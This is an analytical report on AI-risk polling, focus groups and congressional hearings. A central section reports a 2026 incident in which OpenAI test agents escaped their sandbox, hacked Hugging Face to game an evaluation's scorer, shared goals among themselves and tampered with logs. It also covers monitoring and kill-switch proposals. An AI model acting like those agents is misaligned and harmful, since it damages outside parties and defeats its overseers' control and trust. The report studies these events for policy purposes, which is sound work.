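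Differences in wording also make trends in fear hard to read. In 2023, The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported a Quinnipiac poll that asked whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, and 54% said it would threaten while 31% said it would help. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported the same year that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 2026 question was closer to the second poll's, because it asked about concern that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival. The rise from 54% to 73% in Quinnipiac's polls therefore doesn't measure how much fear grew.

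*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac asked about these goals separately. In its poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, which left unclear whether voters ranked safety above competition. The Fox News question made voters choose, but its wording may have favoured caution because "careful" is an attractive word. Voters might have divided more evenly between "slower" and "faster".

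Pollsters can also mention a policy's drawbacks in the question. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and support was still 86%. But 77% of the same people wanted to slow or stop development, so most of them would have considered the slowdown a benefit. Mentioning higher prices or lost jobs would have been a stronger test of their support.

Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a survey of 2,036 people by the nonprofit Fathom in January and February 2026. Support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation would require the United States to give up some control. Fathom says that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained priorities even after respondents read about the trade-offs.

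Briefing people before polling them, as the Maryland weapons survey did, can give them some reason to assume that a capable AI system must also be autonomous. In the introduction to an earlier questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) said that programs learned from examples and became "somewhat autonomous", and that "as a result" they can increasingly solve complex problems in their own way. This presents autonomy and problem-solving ability as parts of one development.

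### Which designs people choose in seven countries

The most thorough test of trade-offs is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read about benefits and risks.

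Each proposal had three features: its objective (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening technological innovation), its developer (government authorities or technology firms) and its scope (national or international). Participants picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced the choice.

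Safety mattered most. Proposals with that objective won 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation, while the advantages of government over firms and of international over national rules were only about 3 points each. The 12-point figure understates the preference somewhat, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective and it could not influence the choice. If q is the share who chose safety when the objectives differed, then

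0.12 = 0.57 × (q − (1 − q))

which makes q about 0.61. So people chose safety roughly six times in ten, compared with the eight in ten Americans who told Quinnipiac that safety should come before innovation. Part of the gap comes from the other countries, since the preference was weaker in most of them than in the United States. Inattentive participants, whom the main analysis includes, also pull the figure towards one half. But much of it probably reflects what happens when people have to consider other features at the same time. They still prefer safety, though by less than a simple question suggests.

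| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
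| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not significant (p = .072) | Government | National |

The lack of an American preference for international rules fits Fathom's finding that support for cooperation depends on who would be in control.

The ratings confirm that agree-or-disagree answers reveal little. Even the features that lost in the choices, such as regulation by technology firms, averaged above the midpoint of the scale. If Lundgren and Tallberg had collected only ratings, they could have reported support for both government regulation and regulation by firms.

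The study also provides some evidence that misunderstanding AI is not the main reason people demand regulation. Those who correctly answered all three factual questions about AI, which concerned face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, supported regulation more than others did. But three questions are a limited test of knowledge, and none of them required an understanding of autonomy.

A proposal's objective, author and reach do not determine whether it would restrict capability, autonomy or use. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean testing powerful models, requiring approval for an agent's actions or punishing fraudsters. A fourth feature could state whether a rule applies to the most powerful systems, to systems that act without approval, or to harmful uses. Half of the participants could first read about a very capable system that acts only on command. If this made them choose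 autonomy rules more often, the experiment would show that conflating capability with autonomy affected a policy choice.

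## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and its effect on opinion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Opinion experiments mostly use hypothetical assistants and weapons, but this was a real case of AI acting without instructions. The companies have published enough detail to compare what the agents did with what newspapers and politicians said about them.

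### What the agents were asked to do

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them without all the safeguards of its public products. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of the models ran as separate agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

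Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages to each other. Agents that were stuck found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and began looking for help in other organisations' systems. From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

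OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Other agents refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from end to end, but also referred to an "attacker" who might be using a model with its safeguards removed. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the intruders were its own agents, and said so publicly on 21 July.

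For those few days, misuse was the natural explanation. Even after analysing a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face did not know that nobody had ordered the break-in. Newspaper readers could hardly be expected to tell misuse from misalignment when the victim of the attack could not.

### What is still in dispute

The first disagreement is over the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they had a cheat that worked on any task within four hours. By this account, they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating. OpenAI's August account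 largely agrees, and adds that its scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

People also disagree about whether the agents were following instructions. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, said that the system "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". Forlini notes that OpenAI's August report omitted the exact prompt, so outsiders could not check his claim. But the agents' written reasoning is evidence against it. One agent wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

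Cools's claim that people had decided to switch off the safeguards is better supported. People also missed several warnings. As early as late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not using it on this evaluation. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

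### How autonomous were they?

People gave the agents a goal but did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. The agents chose their own means and took steps without approval.

It is less clear whether any of the agents pursued a goal that nobody had set. Most were still trying to pass the test, but some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. No person set these goals, although they all grew out of the test. Most of the agents therefore showed the middle degree of autonomy, and a few came close to the strongest.

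The incident also shows that autonomy can vary widely while capability stays the same. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The software and standing instructions of the public version of ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold without making the model less capable.

Capability still mattered a great deal. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*) that the industry had run tests like this for years, but the models had become more powerful. A weaker model, left just as unsupervised, would probably have failed to get out. It is correct to conclude from the incident that unsupervised systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. It would be a mistake to attribute the lack of supervision to the models' skill, because it resulted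 from OpenAI's arrangements.

OpenAI's safety policy combines capability and autonomy in its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires a model to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems "without human intervention". Safety experts thought the models had reached this threshold, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

### "Rogue"

The word "rogue" caught on in coverage of the incident. The magazine's first report, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), used the word in its headline and also said that the agent "ran amok". Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI had disclosed a system going rogue. OpenAI did not use the word in its July statement or its August summary. Axios used a plainer headline, *OpenAI says Hugging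 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Experts mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether to call it "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that the model had developed malicious goals. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts that the models kept the objective they had been given, but calls it deeply misleading to say that they "didn't go rogue". Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* still describes a complex operation carried out "with considerable autonomy".

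A reader who takes "rogue" to mean rebellion will overestimate the agents' autonomy by about one degree. That is a smaller error than seeing autonomy where there is none, and the reader isn't confusing capability with autonomy, because the evidence in the story was about autonomy.

Some political language came closer to conflating capability with autonomy. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argued that models get better at escaping their controls as they become more capable. This is defensible, since getting out of a secure system takes skill. But the word "cages" suggests that the models want freedom, when these agents were trying to get a better score.

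Other critics thought the language protected OpenAI. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called it "a convenient framing" that let the company avoid responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare said, "The apology doubles as an advertisement". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel suggested that talk of AI going rogue might have been meant to blur people's ideas of what AI can do.

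The "rogue" framing did not stop most people in Britain from holding the company responsible. After reports of AI systems getting into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked who was most responsible for such incidents. Of those polled, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the organisation whose systems were breached. Like the participants in Carro and Lagnado's bank hack experiments, most people seem able to believe that an AI acted by itself and still hold its developer responsible. However, YouGov did not compare different descriptions of the incident, so the word "rogue" may have somewhat reduced the share who chose the company.

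### Testing the story on focus groups

In the weeks after the incident, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August, participants turned a dial to show their reaction to each part of a script as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) omits the number of groups and participants and who paid for the work. The firm calls one script "pro-safety" and the other, about the benefits of AI, "opposition". These labels suggest that the client wants regulation.

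In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

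A real event would plausibly persuade people who distrust AI company executives, and Pauketat and colleagues also expected real conduct to influence people more than descriptions of an invented assistant. But the evidence is thin, because Engagious gives no scores for either round and a few small groups can't show how common a reaction is among voters. Participants in a group also influence one another, so one person's horror may lead others to react the same way.

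Besides adding the incident to the script, Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants then mentioned *Terminator*, *2001* and *I, Robot*. The incident may have made them think of machines with wills of their own, or they may only have been responding to the script's mention of Hollywood. A randomised experiment would separate these explanations if half of the participants read the executives' warnings and half read about the incident, with everything else the same.

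Message testing also aims to find the version that persuades, rather than to learn what people believe, so a client has no reason to include facts that weaken the effect. Engagious summarises its story as a model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". The summary leaves out that OpenAI had set the model a hacking task and reduced its safeguards. Participants who knew this might have been just as alarmed but more interested in punishing the company.

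In the first round, before the incident was added to the script, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The incident may have changed what participants feared, but support for the policies did not require it.

The incident also made a broad set of dangers more believable. Engagious's "future problems" included people using AI to cause catastrophes, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans "all-by-itself". If a story about unsupervised agents made all three more credible, participants may have treated evidence of autonomy as evidence about misuse. That inference would have been reasonable, because the story was also evidence of great hacking ability, which a criminal could use.

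### Does this kind of fear crowd out other concerns?

Khlaaf thinks the "rogue" story distracts people from a company's carelessness. An older and broader objection is that talk of AI threatening humanity distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and answers by asking why people shouldn't care about both.

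In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people can care about both catastrophic risks and current harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, exposure to stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up.

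Institutions are different because legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show whether concern about existential risk displaces attention to other problems in institutions. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the same overview, argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

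*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. It cites Grunewald (2023), who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as interest in existential risk grew. Attention to current harms might still have grown faster if existential risk had not competed for it. The evidence also predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

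Later evidence is indirect, but most of it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the October AP-NORC poll found protecting workers about as popular a priority as human control of AI. Hou and colleagues' catastrophe warnings worsened participants' opinions of AI's effect on society in general, which looks more like worry spreading than shifting from one subject to another.

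Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and privacy before telling people about the Hugging Face incident. If that order works, concern about present harms makes people more willing to listen to warnings about future ones. None of this shows which subject a committee would choose if it had time for only one hearing.

### Which rules gained support, and would they have helped?

There is no good evidence that the incident made any particular rule more popular with the public. Support was already very high before it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May poll in which 77% of voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that in June, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. Neither pollster appears to have repeated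 the question since, and support for an off-switch could have risen by at most 14 points.

The autumn polls can't show whether the Hugging Face incident changed opinion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but each poll used different wording. Even a clear rise in support for a slowdown would be hard to attribute to the incident, because agents from Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems and Amodei called for slower development.

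The effect on politicians is easier to see. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down its most powerful models. They cited the incident, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, their draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies had heard of the break-in. Reuters reported that another group of representatives proposed independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models.

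The table covers these bills, the main proposals in Engagious's script, the legal liability that 64% of Britons supported in the YouGov survey, and the monitoring that OpenAI has since adopted.

| Proposal | Would it have helped with the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|
| Shutdown on government order | Only after somebody noticed. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done |
| Independent security audits | Possibly, if the auditors examined internal test systems |
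| Government testing of models for risks | Not by itself. The break-in happened during a test |
| Compulsory incident reports | Too late for Hugging Face, but reports of the earlier signs could have led to closer scrutiny |
| Legal liability for the company | It would give companies a reason to be careful, and victims a way to recover losses |
| Export controls on AI chips | No |
| Monitoring of agents during internal tests | Probably, on OpenAI's own estimate |

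Testing is the most awkward case for capability rules, which often require a developer to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. OpenAI was doing that with a research model it never planned to release. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the incident, and a rule that merely required more tests of this kind could have created more opportunities for one. In the YouGov survey, 61% of Britons supported stricter regulation of how companies carry out such tests, a demand much closer to what went wrong.

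A kill switch would have helped mainly if combined with monitoring. OpenAI could already stop its own evaluations, and began doing so on 19 July after an alert made staff suspicious. The staff who saw the alert in June could also have stopped an evaluation, but they misjudged how serious the alert was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This self-imposed autonomy rule addresses cases where staff know about an alert but hesitate to act, as well as cases where they are unaware of a problem.

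The Kill Switch Act also requires reporting of models that hide their actions from monitoring, and METR and Redwood found that agents in the incident had tampered with the logs of what they did. However, the requirement applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is structured testing, and Hugging Face could reply that its servers were never part of the test.

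The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called for compulsory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but has not backed the bill. His company spent several days investigating an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and a shutdown switch in Washington would not have identified them.

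## What members of Congress and their witnesses said

Members of Congress were discussing runaway AI three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their hearings are useful evidence about the confusion of capability with autonomy because members word their own questions instead of choosing from a pollster's answers. Transcripts also show what a member had just heard from a witness, so readers can check whether the member repeated a warning or changed it.

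The fullest record is the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Three hearings dealt with AI regulation in general, one with journalism and one with election deepfakes. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists former staff of Google and OpenAI among the witnesses at the sixth.

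### A tool that needs a licence

At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important to think of GPT-4, then the company's latest model, "as a tool, not a creature, which is easy to get confused". He added that people have a lot of control over how they use it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he had already suggested that the government license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities".

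The two statements are compatible, since a tool can be dangerous enough to need a licence. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (machines that match people at nearly everything), not for the models of 2023.

When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what should trigger a licence, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest threshold but that he would prefer to use capabilities. His examples were the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents, both of which mainly concern misuse. His proposal also covered autonomy, because he wanted licensed models to pass safety tests and gave as one example a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

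Senator Lindsey Graham supported licensing without suggesting that AI had a will of its own. He compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. "But it's a tool," he told Altman later, and compared it with ladders, whose makers can be sued. Graham also separated autonomy from capability, much as the Pentagon's directive does, when he asked whether a drone could "select a target itself", as opposed to flying to coordinates that a person had entered. Altman said that it could be done, but that nobody should allow it.

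Christina Montgomery of IBM also called AI "just a tool", but drew the opposite conclusion, that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud.

Blumenthal misread a warning in a different way. He quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's "continued existence", then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". This briefly turned a warning about human extinction into one about unemployment, which requires neither misuse nor a machine acting unprompted. Altman made his remark about tools and creatures in his reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named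 his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. Fortune (2025) contrasts his 2023 proposal with a May 2025 Senate hearing that focused on winning the AI race. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach at that hearing. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that nobody at a hearing with Altman seemed to regard AI as more than a "Mere Tool".

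Even in 2023, some critics wanted more than a capability rule. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said Altman's proposals should also have limited the use of AI in policing and the use of biometric data.

### Three experts describe different dangers

The second hearing took place on 25 July 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is especially useful because the three witnesses emphasised different dangers.

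Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sorted risks by when they might arrive. He said that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, that misuse would become more serious as models improved at science and engineering, and that later still, models might threaten humanity as they became "truly autonomous". He spent most of his opening statement on misuse, particularly biological weapons. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could supply some of the expert knowledge needed to make such weapons, though "incompletely and unreliably". He expected that within two or three years it might supply all the missing steps, which would enable many more people to carry out an attack.

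Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how people could keep power "forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". His main concern was systems that pursue badly specified goals, which he called the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He gave the example of social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks, which learned to do so by manipulating users.

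Russell's proposals included a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He proposed the kill switch almost exactly three years before the Hugging Face incident. He also suggested that computers should run only code that they can prove is safe, instead of everything that doesn't look like a virus. That safeguard would apply whether a criminal or a rogue AI had written the code.

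 Yoshua Bengio gave senators a way to keep the dangers apart, in the form of four factors for governments to consider.

| Bengio's factor | What it covers | A rule that might address it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use a powerful system, and under what duties | Licences for people and organisations |
| Alignment | Whether the system acts as its makers intend | Proof of safe behaviour before release |
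| Intellectual power | The algorithms, computing power and data behind the system | Extra testing above a set amount of computing power |
| Scope of action | The harm a system can do directly, for example through the internet, or indirectly through people | Limits on what the system can connect to |

Intellectual power is close to capability, but scope of action is not quite the same as autonomy. An agent that can reach the whole internet but needs approval for every click has wide scope and little autonomy, while a controller that runs one sealed machine unattended has narrow scope and a lot of autonomy. Even this careful scheme had no separate category for how closely a person supervises the system.

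### What the senators took up

No senator referred to Bengio's four factors during the hearing. Most of the questions followed interests that the senators already had.

| Senator | Main subjects raised with the witnesses |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Elections, a new agency, loss of control, incident reports, openly released models |
| Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic, chips from Taiwan, low-paid foreign workers, personal data |
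| Klobuchar | Political deepfakes, voice-cloning scams, researchers' access to social media data |
| Blackburn | Privacy, musicians' livelihoods, music recommendations |

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, in order to keep chips and models away from people who might misuse them. Hawley took it up, but asked instead about banning Chinese components and about what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei replied that he had been thinking "in the other direction", about where American products end up.

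Hawley also talked often about control, but he meant control by companies. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. Some poll respondents may mean the same by "human control", and an AI that obeyed those corporations perfectly would make that outcome worse.

The senators' press releases show the same selection. Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* opens with his warning to "beware of what it will do", but the first subject it covers is election security.

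### "On its own"

Blumenthal's speech at the start of the second round of questions is the clearest candidate for conflation in either transcript. He said that the witnesses had described superhuman AI in terms of its biological effects, such as viruses and pandemics. The phrase suggested to him AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". He said such an AI might also decide by itself that Joe Biden shouldn't be president, or that somebody should poison Washington's water supply.

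Amodei had described people using AI to make biological weapons. Blumenthal left out the people and described the AI itself as the attacker. He apparently treated evidence that a model could supply expert knowledge as evidence that it might act unprompted.

Blumenthal had some justification, however. Russell and Bengio had both warned of losing control, and Amodei's own list of risks included autonomous models. Blumenthal may simply have combined the three witnesses' warnings in one example. A few sentences later he distinguished "malign actors" from "mistakes by AI" and from "malign operation of AI itself", so he probably understood the difference between misuse and autonomy.

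Blumenthal applied a forecast about the misuse of AI to superhuman AI, a danger that two of his witnesses thought less predictable or more distant. He said all the witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei's forecast of two or three years was for help with biological weapons, and he answered that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said the wait could be a few years or a couple of decades.

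Any effect on the rules Blumenthal wanted is harder to see. He used the speech to argue for an agency that would set standards and research countermeasures, but he had already proposed such an agency in his opening statement. He later asked about "safety brakes", Microsoft's name for a way to shut a system down. That rule addresses autonomy, and it fits the danger of an AI that spreads by itself. Amodei supported it, arguing that some dangerous models would pass their safety tests.

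Blumenthal also asked about Auto-GPT, software that let a chatbot take actions on the internet. Marcus had said at the first hearing that it frightened him. Amodei explained that people were "commandeering" systems that their makers had not designed as agents. He said the results were not yet very effective but might be "a taste of the future". He thus told the subcommittee that autonomy can be added to an existing model, and that the model's limited ability kept the result fairly harmless.

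In his opening statement, Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary" and that the science-fiction image of a device out of control held their attention. His account of these conversations may be accurate, but people who approach a senator are not a random sample. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in 2026 to choose between fear of AI out of control and fear of its misuse, more of them chose misuse.

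### Three beliefs across fifteen hours

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, totaling 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach listed the witnesses and their affiliations, grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, and wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI. This is a reasonable way to find recurring ideas, but it does not measure how common each one was.

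Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up.

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Russell put the value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more, and Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer.
- AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing.
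- American AI serves American values in a contest with other countries. Senator Chris Coons, for example, wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy, in contrast to China's.

The study did not code for autonomy, so it can't show how often senators described AI as acting by itself. Statements that AI development is inevitable are easy to mistake for such descriptions. Blumenthal called the development of AI an "inexorable flow", but he was talking about chips, algorithms and companies in a gold rush. People may describe both an unstoppable industry and an unstoppable machine as "out of control", although they are different problems.

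Leach argues that the belief in inevitability made Blumenthal and Altman unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting the companies that build it. That seems too strong. Blumenthal said that a pause was not going to happen, but he also wanted licences for high-risk development, and a regulator that can refuse a licence can slow a company down. The study also leaves out Marcus's answer to Booker that there were "more genies yet to come", such as machines that can improve themselves. Marcus also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall systems after release.

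The paper says that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. If the count of ten is right, industry representatives were just under half of the witnesses, not nearly two-thirds, which weakens the claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry.

Leach treats AI as a tool, quoting Emily Bender's view that the term "AI" makes machines sound like "autonomous thinking entities" even though people and companies create and use them. But the paper also describes "human-out-of-the-loop" agents that transfer control from users to machines and the companies that build them. A researcher who starts from Bender's position will naturally look for exaggeration in the testimony, while one who starts from Bengio's might have searched the same 15 hours for warnings that senators ignored.

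### From loss of control to hacking

By September 2025, AI agents were on sale and witnesses described them to Congress. In the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing, the economist Samuel Hammond cited figures from METR and said that the length of the tasks AI agents can perform was doubling every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do tasks that take human engineers two hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would bring that to about nine hours, more than a working day.

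Hammond called this "progress in AI autonomy", but it is at least as much a measure of capability. It shows how long a job an agent can finish without help, not how long people let it work unsupervised. Coming from an expert, this wording could have led members of Congress to think that capability and autonomy are the same thing.

The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked Hammond for his biggest concern about AI that can build its own successors. He said it was that "we lose control in some manner", either over the AIs themselves or through powerful capabilities spreading too widely. Mace took this to mean AI that could hack every system and power grid in the world at once. Hammond agreed that there would be attacks on infrastructure and added the example of a high-school student hacking the school's computers. Mace then mentioned medical records.

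Within a few exchanges, Mace and Hammond had moved from discussing machines beyond human control to discussing a teenager with a powerful tool. Hammond had mentioned both dangers in one sentence, so Mace did not exactly misunderstand him, but she never asked about the loss of human control. Blumenthal had shifted in the opposite direction, from misuse to machines acting alone.

Mace said that Elon Musk expected the "singularity" by 2026. Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive" and leaned towards 2029. Minutes later, Representative John McGuire mistakenly told Hammond that Hammond himself had predicted 2026. If members can mix up a witness's prediction that quickly, they can presumably also mix up whether a witness was describing the actions of a criminal or a machine.

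The other two witnesses used the word "autonomous" for different purposes, Nicol Turner Lee to argue for regulation and Kinsey Fabrizio to promote AI. Turner Lee, of Brookings, wanted human oversight of "automated and autonomous decisions", and later described an algorithm that judges somebody unworthy of a home loan. Fabrizio, of the Consumer Technology Association, praised "autonomous systems that can manage everyday tasks" and called AI a personal assistant. She also asked Congress for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws.

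### Practical help, then fear of destruction

On 3 March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes the hearing as a deliberate turn away from doomsday scenarios. A medical AI executive promised that AI "will not replace physicians". Brittany Ng of Siemens reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime and asked lawmakers to distinguish industrial from consumer AI in any regulation.

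Ng's distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate tools from agents. A factory system may run for weeks without approval, while a consumer chatbot may do nothing until somebody types. Even Damion Shelton, a maker of humanoid robots, raised the danger of spying by people. He told the hearing that Chinese robots have security flaws and send data to remote servers.

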